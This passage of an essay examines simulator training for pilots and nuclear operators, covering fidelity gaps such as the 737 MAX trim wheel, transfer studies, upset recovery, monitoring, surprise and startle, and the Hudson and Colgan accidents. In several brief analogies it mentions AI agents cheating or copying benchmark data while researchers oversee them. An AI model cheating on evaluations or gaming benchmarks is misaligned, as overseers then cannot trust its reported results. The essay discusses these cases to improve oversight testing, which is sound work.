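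The FAA estimated that upgrading existing simulators for the new training tasks would cost $72.7 million. Owners can instead leave a simulator unchanged and use it only for the approach to a stall, stopping at the warning. This is a reasonable compromise because greater accuracy is worth paying for only if the simulator will be used for training that needs it.

### What the builders did not model

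A simulator reproduces only what its builders knew about and chose to include. The NRC's rule seems to reflect this limit, since it requires correct responses only to conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond". Better graphics, a stronger platform or a faster computer will not add a fault that the model leaves out.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. Boeing did not explain it in the pilots' manual, and pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator session. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

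After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure, which was to switch off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail and, if necessary, adjust the tail by turning a wheel in the cockpit. The crew of the second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, switched off the motor, but at their high speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the wheel enough. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

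In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that it had needed to correct the software of its 737 MAX simulators, which had not properly reproduced some flight conditions, including how hard the manual trim wheel was to turn at high speed. The simulators had high physical fidelity in this respect, because the wheel looked right and was in the right place, but it did not behave like the real one. A pilot who practised turning it in the simulator could have come away believing that it would be manageable in flight.

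More time in those simulators would not have exposed the problem. The usual tests might also have missed it, because engineers compare a simulator with the aircraft only in the conditions they think to check. A display like the one for upset training can warn instructors only about gaps that the builders know of.

Comparing real incidents with the simulator can reveal some of these gaps. For example, running the 1977 Davis-Besse incident on the manufacturer's simulator would have shown, before the Three Mile Island accident, that the simulator could not reproduce the misleading readings. A laboratory could similarly check whether its training exercises include each new kind of error or cheating found in its agents' work, although it would still miss the kinds that nobody has caught.

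When the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator first, with exercises that included false sensor readings and turning the trim wheel by hand. Pilots can now rehearse the fault that caused the two crashes only because investigators worked out what the simulator needed to reproduce.

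## How transfer is measured and what controlled studies found

Researchers usually measure transfer by how much practice in the real aircraft a simulator saves. One group learns entirely in the aircraft, while another also practises in a simulator. The researchers then compare how many hours in the aircraft each group needs to reach the same standard.

Suppose the aircraft-only group needs C hours, and a group with S hours in the simulator needs E hours in the aircraft. There are two standard measures:

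- Percent transfer is (C − E) / C, the share of aircraft time that the simulator saves.
- The transfer effectiveness ratio is (C − E) / S, the aircraft hours saved per hour in the simulator.

If C is 10, S is 5 and E is 7, the simulator saves three hours in the aircraft. Percent transfer is 3/10, or 30 percent, and the transfer effectiveness ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. The simulator group practises for 12 hours in total instead of 10, so the school saves money only if a simulator hour costs less than 0.6 of an aircraft hour. Both measures are negative if the simulator group needs longer in the aircraft than the other group.

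### Diminishing returns

The first hours in a simulator usually save the most flight training time. In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple ground trainer. All of them learned to fly in a Piper Cherokee, a light aircraft. The table covers the students who passed their final flight check.

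| Hours in trainer | Students | Average hours in aircraft | Aircraft hours saved | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Saved per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three trainer hours saved 1.72 hours in the aircraft, while each of the last four saved only about ten minutes. The average for all 11 hours, 0.68 aircraft hours saved per trainer hour, does not show this decline. With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22, so a trainer hour had to save at least 0.73 aircraft hours to pay for itself. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that additional trainer time stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hours.

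That break-even point is uncertain. The averages leave out students who failed, and the pass rate ranged from 93 percent in the three-hour group to 59 percent in the 11-hour group. The difference could easily be chance in groups this small, but the averages may also compare students of different ability. Povenmire and Roscoe also used graded flights to estimate when each student reached the standard. By this measure, the average savings were similar, but individual students varied so much that the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29).

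In a 1969 experiment, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11.0 aircraft hours, compared with 7.2 on the corresponding measure in the later experiment. The gap may be due to chance, but the trainers were new in 1969 and the instructors liked them. By the later experiment the trainers often broke down, and instructors tended to keep them for days when the weather was too bad to fly. A transfer effectiveness ratio therefore depends on the training programme as well as the machine, and a school that buys the same simulator may get a different ratio.

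This may help explain why Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use ground trainers, even after reviewing 19 studies spanning 56 years.

In 1992 Hays and colleagues published a meta-analysis of flight simulator training, carried out for the US Navy's training research centre. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, they examined 247 articles and reports and found 26 experiments with enough information to analyse, 19 of them on jet pilots. More than 90 percent of the comparisons in the jet experiments favoured training with both a simulator and the aircraft over training with the aircraft alone. This is good evidence that simulators help, but a count of favourable comparisons doesn't measure how much they help. If the simulator groups practised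 for longer in total, some of the benefit may have come from the extra practice.

### Testing skills for emergencies

Hours saved is a poor measure for emergencies, because most of them can't be rehearsed in the real system. To measure the hours saved for a broken steam generator tube, a plant would have to put crews through repeated real leaks until they could handle one.

It is also poorly suited to recurrent training, because experienced pilots and operators have already reached the standard and there are few hours to save. Their employers need to know whether they would succeed at the first attempt, perhaps months after their last session.

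Researchers therefore look for a substitute for the real emergency. They can train people in a basic simulator and test them in a better one, as the Volpe researchers did when they trained pilots without motion and tested them with it. This lets researchers safely give every pilot the same fault in the same weather. But it can't show that the better simulator matches the real aircraft. If both simulators make a trim wheel too easy to turn, pilots can learn the wrong lesson and still pass the test.

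A specially equipped aircraft exposes pilots to real forces and some real fear. But they know a safety pilot will take over if they fail, and they usually know an upset is coming. The test aircraft may also handle quite differently from an airliner, so recovering it doesn't prove that they could recover the aircraft they fly at work.

An unannounced scenario tests whether people can recognise a problem they were not expecting. Landman (2023), for example, used a surprise test to compare two ways of training pilots for stalls. A surprise test is more like the start of a real emergency than an announced one is, but people in a simulator still know that they are physically safe. It also works best once, because people who have had one surprise are likely to suspect another.

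Nuclear operators have no equivalent of the specially equipped aircraft, because nobody would deliberately cause a serious accident at a power plant to test a crew. Evidence about how operators handle such accidents therefore comes mostly from simulators.

### Upset training tested in the air

Upset recovery is one of the few emergency skills that researchers have taught on the ground and then tested in flight. *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report* (Gawron and Jones, 2002) compared five groups of eight pilots, all in their probationary year at US airlines and none with a military background. The first group had neither upset training nor aerobatic experience, the second had only aerobatic experience, the third had only classroom and simulator upset training, the fourth had both, and the fifth had upset training in flight. The test aircraft was a Learjet modified to handle like an airliner.

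All 40 pilots, including those without upset training, recovered from an upset caused by windshear. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether upset training helps, though Gawron and Jones took it as clear evidence that training works. Few pilots knew how to use bank to recover when the nose was too high. Very few thought to set the engines to different power to counter a roll caused by the rudder or ailerons, and recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate.

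Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009) report in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* that Gawron found no significant difference among the five groups over eight upsets. But with groups of eight, the experiment could have missed a large benefit from the training.

Rogers and colleagues also describe a 2005 study by Roessingh that found no benefit. Two groups learned aerobatics on desktop simulators, one with a more realistic layout of controls, and a third group had no simulator training. All three groups then had five hours of aerobatic lessons in a real aircraft before the test, and they performed about equally well. The lessons may have let the third group catch up, so the study can't show how the simulator groups would have done on their first flight. That first flight is closer to the situation of an airline pilot, who would face a real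 upset without having just had those lessons.

Rogers and colleagues tested student pilots on their first attempts to recover a real aircraft from an upset. The students could fly on instruments but had never done aerobatics. The trained group had ten hours of classes and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator, an inexpensive desktop program, while the control group had neither. In the air, each student closed their eyes while a safety pilot put the aircraft into an upset. When told to look, the student tried to return to straight and level flight while losing as little altitude as possible.

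In the first round, 28 trained pilots and 30 controls flew a Beech Bonanza. The trained pilots pulled out of dives more firmly and in most upsets adjusted the throttle sooner, but they did not lose significantly less altitude in any of the four upsets. Rogers and colleagues blamed the habit of making only small control movements, which are enough for ordinary flying. The training had weakened this habit, but not enough, and had also taught some poor techniques, such as always levelling the wings before pulling out of a dive.

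The researchers improved the training and ran another experiment with 25 trained pilots and 26 controls, using an aerobatic aircraft, the Super Decathlon. This time the trained pilots lost less altitude on average than the controls in every upset, but the difference was statistically significant only in the two nose-low upsets.

Leland, Rogers and colleagues then tested whether a much more sophisticated simulator would do better, in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training* (2009). They gave another 25 students the same ten hours of classes, five hours on the desktop program and some time in a centrifuge, a simulator cabin on a rotating arm that can produce the sustained forces of a real upset. The students then took the same test in the Super Decathlon. The table gives altitude losses in feet, with the smallest loss during the safety pilots' own training for comparison.

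| Starting position | No training | Desktop simulator | Desktop and centrifuge | Best by a safety pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 728 | 565 | 600 | 220 |
| Nose high, upright | 340 | 331 | 213 | Gained 50 |
| Nose low, inverted | 1,069 | 949 | 885 | 350 |
| Nose high, inverted | 465 | 382 | 368 | Gained 30 |

The centrifuge made little difference overall. The group trained in it lost significantly less altitude than the desktop group in only one of the four upsets, in which the aircraft was upright with its nose high. Two of the four authors worked for the centrifuge's manufacturer and expected it to do better, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain this result.

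The comparison was not quite fair, though. Because of motion sickness and scheduling problems, the centrifuge students averaged only 2.5 of their planned five hours of training. Some also waited as long as four weeks for the flight test, while the desktop group trained weekly and flew within two weeks of finishing.

Both kinds of training left pilots far behind the safety pilots. Desktop training closed about a third of the gap between an untrained pilot's average and the best safety-pilot recovery when the aircraft was upright with its nose low, and about a sixth when it was inverted. These figures somewhat exaggerate the remaining gap, because a single best recovery is better than an experienced pilot's average.

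The averages also leave out the pilots who failed to recover. In the nose-low inverted upset, the safety pilot had to take over from six of the desktop-trained pilots and eight of the controls to keep the aircraft from going too fast. In a real airliner upset, recovering at all matters most, and the experiment was too small to show whether the training made recovery more likely.

Part of the trained pilots' advantage may come from their greater flight experience, which averaged 201 hours compared with 161 for the controls. Only the trained pilots had classes, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the simulator.

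The pattern of results fits what the simulator could reproduce. The desktop program was fairly realistic in fast, nose-low dives, where the trained pilots clearly did better. It simulated flight near a stall poorly, and nose-high recoveries take place there. To recover from one kind of stall in the program, pilots had to push the stick forward far enough to simulate weightlessness for a second or two. In the real aircraft, they only had to relax their pull on the stick briefly. Practising the exaggerated response could have made them worse at recovering the real aircraft.

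Airline pilots have far more experience than these students, so they might learn more from the same lessons. But Rogers and colleagues estimated in 2009 that airline pilots typically had about four hours of classes and perhaps one hour in a simulator, compared with ten hours of each in the experiment.

Rogers and colleagues describe a survey in which pilots who had taken in-flight upset training said it had greatly improved their ability to recover, but most could not remember various details of what they had learned.

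### Whether monitoring can be trained

A pilot can start recovering from an upset only after somebody notices it. Monitoring is also the part of a pilot's job that most resembles overseeing AI research. In the NASA report *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) examined whether training can improve monitoring.

They argue that monitoring mainly means making sense of a situation. A skilled pilot knows roughly what the aircraft should be doing and what each reading should be. If the autopilot is supposed to level off at 10,000 feet and the aircraft keeps descending, the pilot is surprised and tries to find out why. Someone with no clear expectation could look at the same altimeter and see nothing wrong.

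This makes monitoring hard to teach as a routine. Researchers have tracked pilots' eye movements but have not found a pattern of scanning the whole flight deck that accounts for expertise. Eye tracking also doesn't measure whether a pilot has understood a reading. In the recordings, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring mostly looked at the same things, though they would probably miss less if they divided the instruments between them.

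Mumaw and colleagues reviewed studies of training in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and elite sport. In medicine, mainly surgery, researchers identified the information that mattered most to decisions and trained people to notice and use it. In driving, they taught people to look for clues to hazards that had not yet appeared, such as a ball rolling into the road ahead of a child.

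Two particularly useful airline research programmes used realistic simulator scenarios both for teaching and for measuring the results. One taught crews a sequence for working together, which included agreeing in advance on what to monitor and what to say aloud. The other worked out what pilots need to do to stay aware of their situation, built a course around it, and tested the course in a study.

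Based on this work, Mumaw and colleagues recommend a repeated cycle in which pilots learn the ideas behind a situation, have a briefing, fly it in a simulator and discuss it afterwards. For a descent through busy airspace, they might first study how the autopilot chooses when to descend, then agree in the briefing on which readings would show that it was descending too late. They would then try to catch a late descent in the simulator, and in the debriefing they could explain what they had expected and when they first had doubts.

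Mumaw and colleagues call this cycle promising and likely to be powerful. They base this judgement on lessons from several fields, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that crews who used the cycle caught more problems months later.

Crews can learn to work around the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described, though telling pilots to stay vigilant doesn't prevent them. Crews can finish other jobs before a busy part of the flight, tell each other when something else needs their attention, and agree on how far the aircraft may stray before the monitoring pilot speaks up. Similarly, a researcher supervising AI agents could write down what result to expect from an experiment and what would be a reason to stop it.

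### What simulators reveal about crew errors

Nuclear plants need to estimate how often operators make particular mistakes because their risk assessments calculate how combinations of broken equipment and human error could damage the reactor. Serious accidents are too rare to estimate these rates by counting real cases, so much of the evidence comes from simulators.

Human reliability analysis is the practice of estimating these error rates. An analyst considers how much time a crew has, how clear the readings and procedures are, and what else is going on, then predicts the probability that the crew will fail. Because analysts use many methods, regulators and researchers from ten countries, along with people from the industry, tested the predictions against real crews at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports the results.

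Fourteen licensed crews dealt with broken steam generator tubes and losses of feedwater, including more complex versions of each. In one task, crews lost the normal supply of water to the steam generators and had to start cooling the reactor another way before the generators boiled dry. The analysts made their predictions without knowing how the crews had done.

Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared the methods with one another, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. Methods that share a mistake can agree and still be wrong. The Halden study compared analysts' predictions, and the reasons behind them, with what crews did. An analyst might predict the right failure rate for a task but blame a lack of time when the real problem was a confusing procedure, so a plant that acted on the analysis would fix the wrong thing.

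A main finding was that crews responded differently to the same scenario, even when they saw the same indications. Most methods cannot predict this because they estimate how an average crew would perform and treat differences between crews as random. Other research has found that some of these differences are reliably related to characteristics of the people and teams, so better methods might predict part of the variation.

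The NRC found strengths and weaknesses in every method. It recommended better guidance for analysts, closer study of what makes a task difficult, and work on combining the methods' strengths. Only one team had applied each method, with one exception, so a poor prediction could have been due to either the analysts or the method.

Fourteen crews are also too few to measure a rare error. If one crew in 20 would fail a task, there is a 49 percent chance that all 14 succeed (0.95^14). The study therefore used a Bayesian calculation with a Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral starting assumption. If f of n crews fail, the estimated failure rate is (f + 0.5) / (n + 1). For no failures among 14 crews, this gives 3.3 percent, which is more sensible than zero but depends heavily on the starting assumption.

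An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few crews. A rate of 10 percent could mean that every crew fails one time in ten, in which case the plant should probably improve the procedure or the equipment. It could also mean that one crew in ten fails nearly every time and needs retraining. To distinguish these cases, a plant would have to test each crew several times with altered scenarios, because one attempt per crew is not enough.

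## Predictable scenarios and the response to surprise

Airline pilots usually know roughly what will go wrong in a proficiency check before it starts, because much the same manoeuvres come up each time, often at the same moment in the flight. An engine failure on takeoff, for instance, often comes near the speed at which it is too late to stop on the runway, so the pilot is waiting for it with a foot ready on the rudder pedal.

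On an ordinary flight, the crew has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is before responding. A pilot who knows the simulator syllabus can skip both steps and practise only the response. Similarly, a reviewer who has been told that an AI agent copied its training data from a benchmark only has to find the copied part, which is much easier than deciding whether anything is wrong.

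### The same emergencies without warning

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested how much advance warning matters. According to Aviation Week's *NASA*, 18 experienced Boeing 747 captains and first officers took part in the NASA simulator study. They faced three emergencies that airlines must cover in recurrent training: a stall, windshear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. The researchers presented each one both in the familiar way used in training and unexpectedly, in circumstances more like a real flight.

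The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but less appropriately and far less uniformly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Casner, Geven and Williams concluded that airline training may produce memorised skills that work mainly in the training situation. They recommended that pilots also practise recognising an emergency and choosing the response.

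The variation is a problem for testing as well as for training. Pilots performed similarly in the familiar version but differed widely in the unexpected one, so a check based on the familiar version could not have identified those who would struggle.

The unexpected emergencies came without warning and in a different setting from the training versions, so the unfamiliar setting may explain some of the difficulty. But a real emergency is also likely to come without warning and in an unfamiliar setting. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and colleagues used a simulated upset to study the effect of surprise on 20 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flight hours. Only about 30 percent performed consistently well when a stall was unexpected.

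### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different reactions, though people often use the words interchangeably. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) define startle as a reflex set off by something sudden and intense. The person blinks, their muscles tense and their heart speeds up. For example, a pilot who winces when the windscreen cracks is startled.

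Surprise is a response to events that do not fit a person's understanding of the situation. Suppose the autopilot holds altitude without enough thrust, and the aircraft gradually slows until it stalls. A distracted pilot who had not noticed the falling speed would be surprised, even without a bang or a flash to startle them. The startle reflex ends in moments, but surprise can last longer because the pilot has to find a new explanation.

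Either reaction could interfere with a pilot's response. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) describes high-profile accidents in which surprised pilots did the wrong thing or failed to act in time.

Recent experiments suggest that startle does more immediate harm. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator. In one, heavy cargo seemed to break loose with a loud scrape, and the nose pitched up violently. In another, the main flight display went black. Two of the eight were normal flights. During each event, the pilots also listened to a series of digits and clicked a button once for an odd digit and twice for an even one.

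Pilots answered the digits more slowly when they reported more startle, after the researchers allowed for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise was not significantly associated with their speed. But the digits measured how much attention a pilot had to spare over about half a minute, and could not show whether the pilot had understood the fault. A pilot could also be very surprised by a blank display and still land using the backup display and the view outside.

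A laboratory experiment in Toulouse had much the same result and weakness. Forty-five volunteers, who did not need flying experience, worked on several flight-like computer tasks at once. A loud noise that they had been told to expect made them worse at following radio instructions. An unexpected reversal of the screen's colours did not measurably affect their performance, but they could carry on working without explaining the change.

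Surprise looks more important in studies of accidents. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026), an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes a review in which surprise made the outcome worse in more than 70 percent of the accidents examined. That figure probably overstates the danger of any one surprise, because surprises are also common on ordinary flights and a review of accidents leaves out the ones that crews handled well.

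Hancock and colleagues expect training to reduce surprise more than startle. How surprising an event is depends on what the person knows, which training can change. Startle is largely automatic, and they judge its observed effect on flight safety to be small, so they advise against building training around it. Their argument is reasonable, but it is based on how the two reactions work rather than on a trial that trained pilots and measured both.

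### Practising with varied faults

No airline can rehearse every fault, so it matters whether practice with some faults prepares pilots for others. In 2018 Landman and colleagues compared two ways of organising the same practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft whose behaviour was largely unfamiliar to them.

When one engine fails in such an aircraft, the other engine makes the aircraft turn and roll. The pilot can resist this with the rudder and the ailerons (the panels on the wings that control roll), but these lose their force as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they cannot hold the aircraft steady against full power on one side. If the pilot feels the aircraft slipping out of control and adds power, it turns and rolls harder.

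All the pilots flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour of flying in total, in which either an engine or the rudder failed. Ten of them had predictable practice. Before each new exercise, they heard what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated the exercise several times before moving on to the next fault.

The other ten faced a different type of fault every two runs, and its timing, the side it affected and the wind varied too. They knew beforehand only that something would fail. After the first run of each pair, they learned what the fault had been and what to do about it.

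In the main test, all the pilots took off from a new airport in a crosswind. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised these faults separately but never together, and had to work out for themselves how to land.

| Measure in the test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
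| Power on the good engine when slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final part of the flight spent using unequal power to help control the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |
| Ease of understanding, rated 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| Surprise, rated 1 to 5 | 2.50 | 3.10 |
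| Startle, rated 1 to 5 | 2.10 | 2.65 |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four lost control in the air and four came down somewhere else. Three of the group had added power when the ailerons stopped working.

These effects are large. The gap in landings is 70 percentage points, and the gaps in engine power and in understanding each have a Cohen's d of about 1.3. But each group had only ten pilots, so the 95 percent interval for the gap in landings is wide, from about 27 to 86 points. Varied practice probably helped in this test, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much it would help elsewhere.

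It also doesn't support the simplest explanation, that varied practice makes pilots quicker to recognise a fault. Neither difference in naming times was statistically significant, and only 12 of the 20 pilots named the rudder failure at all. More likely, the varied group better understood how power and speed affected the aircraft and used this to plan the landing.

The benefit may also be narrow. In a second surprise test, unrelated to the practice, the airspeed display gradually fell below the true speed. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to name the problem and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test therefore provides no evidence that varied practice builds a general skill at handling surprises.

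The experiment also leaves open whether training changes surprise but not startle. The varied group reported significantly less surprise. Their startle ratings were lower by almost as much, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

The researchers tested everyone straight after practice, so the benefit might have faded before a pilot's next session months later. They also changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether the missing warnings, the mixed order or the varied conditions mattered most. Three pilots in the varied group lost aileron control during practice and may have learned a lot from the fright, though the difference in landings remained significant without them. Assignment was not fully random either, because the researchers balanced the groups by moving two instructors and a pilot with extra experience of light twin-engined aircraft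 into the predictable group. That should have made it harder for the varied group to do better.

Pilots in both groups rated their practice as almost equally interesting and enjoyable, at 44.7 and 43.9 out of 49. An airline relying on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the varied practice.

### Recovering from the first reaction

If varied practice helps only with related faults, pilots also need something to do when they have no idea what is happening. Researchers at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, and the KLM Flight Academy developed a short routine for this. Masson describes its steps, which borrow their names from the drill for recovering an aircraft from an upset:

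- **Unload:** breathe, relax the muscles and check on the other pilot.
- **Roll:** say aloud what you can see, hear and feel, and build up a shared picture of the situation.
- **Power:** think ahead, question your assumptions and change the plan if necessary.

The routine does not stop the startle reflex, which is physiologically impossible. It is meant to get the crew thinking again sooner.

The team evaluated the routine with 40 KLM pilots during ordinary recurrent training. Trained pilots became better at collecting information and assessing the situation after an unexpected event, and those who practised in the simulator as well as the classroom did significantly better than those who had only the classroom lesson. Participants said they intended to use the routine at work, but Hancock and colleagues report that, in a follow-up, only a small percentage had used it when something unexpected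 happened on a real flight. One possible reason is that the routine is designed for two people and their colleagues had not learned it.

Pausing to breathe and talk after a surprise takes time. A crew with a puzzling display at cruising altitude can usually spare half a minute, but a crew whose engine fails just after takeoff has to control the aircraft first.

### The case for standard scenarios

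There are good reasons to use the fixed syllabus for an emergency like that engine failure. The correct response is known, it has to come within seconds, and a pilot who has repeated it many times can carry it out with little conscious thought. Hancock and colleagues argue that when a threat is known, it is better to train pilots to respond correctly than to be flexible. They also warn that flexibility can make performance worse when a pilot has to go back to a standard procedure.

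The 2018 experiment does not contradict this, because neither group practised until they were proficient, so it didn't test which method is better for mastering a drill. Pilots in the varied group were slower to identify the faults during practice. That may be an acceptable drawback for people who already know the drill, but not for those still learning it.

Standard scenarios also make grading fairer, which matters because pilots who fail have to stop flying. Suppose one captain is tested on an engine failure on a clear day, and another on an engine failure with a weak rudder and a crosswind. If the second captain fails, the examiner cannot easily tell whether that captain is less skilled or just had the harder test.

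If an airline changes its simulator scenarios every year and the average grade falls, it can't tell whether its pilots have lost skill or the scenarios have become harder. Keeping some items the same from year to year lets it distinguish the two.

A check should be fair to pilots, but it should also show how they will perform without warning, which is what passengers need to know. If Casner, Geven and Williams are right, a predictable check treats every pilot equally but doesn't measure this.

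With enough results, an airline can vary the scenarios and still compare pilots fairly. In their simulator study, Chen and colleagues rotated the order of the eight scenarios among the pilots, so that no scenario always came first or last, and used a statistical model to separate differences between scenarios from differences between pilots. An airline could similarly estimate how hard each scenario is from the grades of everyone who has flown it. This works well with hundreds of pilots, but a laboratory with a dozen overseers would have too few results for reliable estimates and would need to keep more of each test the same.

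### Varying the parts of a scenario

Instructors can make a scenario much less predictable while keeping a standard list of faults. The easiest way is to vary the timing. In Landman's varied practice, one engine failure came at 65 knots on the runway, when the pilot should stop, and another at 270 feet, when the pilot should keep climbing. The fault is the same, but the pilot has to choose between two responses instead of preparing one. An instructor could announce the failure until the pilot has mastered both responses, then stop announcing it.

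Combining failures makes a scenario harder to predict and tests whether pilots understand how one problem affects another. The graded nuclear scenarios do this by adding an equipment failure that complicates the crew's response to a larger fault. An examiner has to choose the combinations carefully, though, because if five unrelated faults overwhelm a crew, the cause may be the number of faults rather than a lack of skill.

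Trainers can also tell crews the general scenario but hide the event. Hancock and colleagues describe recurrent training at a business jet operator, where crews chose a scenario but did not know exactly what would go wrong or when. The operator based the scenarios on sources such as its own safety reports and accident investigations. Some crews handled the events well, and others had a simulated accident. The researchers could not interview the crews, record the sessions or design the scenarios, so the study is a useful example of the method but not evidence that it makes crews better.

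First-look grading, the evaluation phase of evidence-based training, and the nuclear limits on reusing test items make it harder for crews to learn the answers in advance, but crews can still predict a scenario's general pattern. Because inspectors expect a major disturbance in every graded nuclear scenario, a crew that has dealt with two small faults can be fairly sure that something bigger is coming.

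A session in which nothing serious happens would break the pattern and show whether crews invent problems because they expect them, as a reviewer might after learning that every test file contains a mistake. However, simulator time is expensive, and a quiet session gives little practice with emergencies. Mixing quiet stretches into longer sessions would be cheaper.

Even then, small cues can give a scenario away. Chen and colleagues always played their digits when a fault was due, so pilots might soon have learned that the digits signaled a fault. In four of the eight scenarios, the researchers therefore played another set of digits when nothing was about to happen. An instructor who stops chatting just before every engine failure gives a similar warning, probably without knowing it.

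## What real emergencies show about simulator training

After a real emergency, investigators usually compare what the crew did with what they had practised. Six events between 2001 and 2011 show that simulator training can help in an emergency nobody rehearsed, but can also prepare people for the wrong situation or leave them with a dangerous habit.

### A ditching nobody had rehearsed

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 flew into a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

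The airline trained its pilots for the loss of both engines, but in circumstances very different from those of the accident. The table uses details from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 1549 |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when the engines failed | 25,000 feet | About 2,800 feet |
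| Restarting an engine | Always worked at the second attempt | Impossible |
| End of the event | One engine running, at 8,000 to 10,000 feet | Landing on water without useful thrust |

Pilots did this exercise when they first qualified on the aircraft, but not in recurrent training. They learned about ditching in a classroom, from a checklist that assumed at least one working engine.

The checklist for losing both engines did not fit the emergency either. Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. That reasoning works only if the engines are about equally likely to fail at any moment. But birds can stop both engines at once, and about 92 percent of reported bird strikes in the United States happened below 3,000 feet. The crew completed about a third of the three-page checklist and never reached the section on ditching.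 The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to run.

The captain immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, although the checklist put this after several steps that the crew had no time to finish. Starting it early kept the aircraft's stall protection fully working.

Training seems to have helped most with teamwork. The first officer had just finished his A320 course, so he knew at once which checklist to use and had it out when the captain asked for it 17 seconds after the bird strike. He then worked on the engines while the captain flew, talked to air traffic control and looked for somewhere to land. The captain credited the airline's training in crew resource management. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' excellent coordination had made the landing more survivable.

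The pilots were less well prepared for the landing itself. The captain believed he had kept to the recommended speed, but the flight recorder showed he was too slow for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a normal margin above a stall. The low speed contributed to a hard landing that damaged the fuselage. The NTSB blamed the low speed partly on stress and workload, and concluded that training in touchdown techniques and the visual illusions of landing on water would have prepared the pilots better.

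A gentle landing would have been difficult even with practice. Investigators later had pilots try the ditching in a simulator, and only one of 12 usable attempts brought the aircraft onto the water at an angle as shallow as its certification assumed. An Airbus test pilot flew that attempt, using a special technique.

The captain was wrong about his speed, so he may also be wrong about what helped him. The cockpit recording is better evidence that the crew worked well together, but nobody can know how well two such experienced pilots would have done without the training. They were also lucky that the aircraft carried rafts, which this flight did not require, and that rescuers were close by. The NTSB counted both among the reasons everyone survived.

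### Stall training without the surprise

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. As the turboprop slowed on its approach, the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, activated and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft had not yet stalled, and the captain could have recovered by lowering the nose and adding full power. Instead, he pulled back on the controls within a second, and the aircraft stalled. The stick pusher then activated three times to lower the nose, and he pulled against it each time. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which made recovery harder.

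Both pilots had practised recovering from an approaching stall several times at Colgan, with no recorded problems. But the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) identifies three ways in which the practice differed from the accident:

- The pilots knew that the stall warning was coming.
- They were already flying by hand, so they never had to take over from the autopilot during a warning.
- They never practised with a particular switch in its icing position, which makes the warning come at a higher speed. The switch was in that position on the accident flight.

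Colgan also taught pilots to recover with very little loss of height, and some of its examiners failed anyone whose altitude changed by more than 100 feet. Pilots can meet that standard before the wing stalls, but after a stall they have to lower the nose and lose height, which the exercise never required them to do. The NTSB noted that Colgan's stall training followed standard industry practice.

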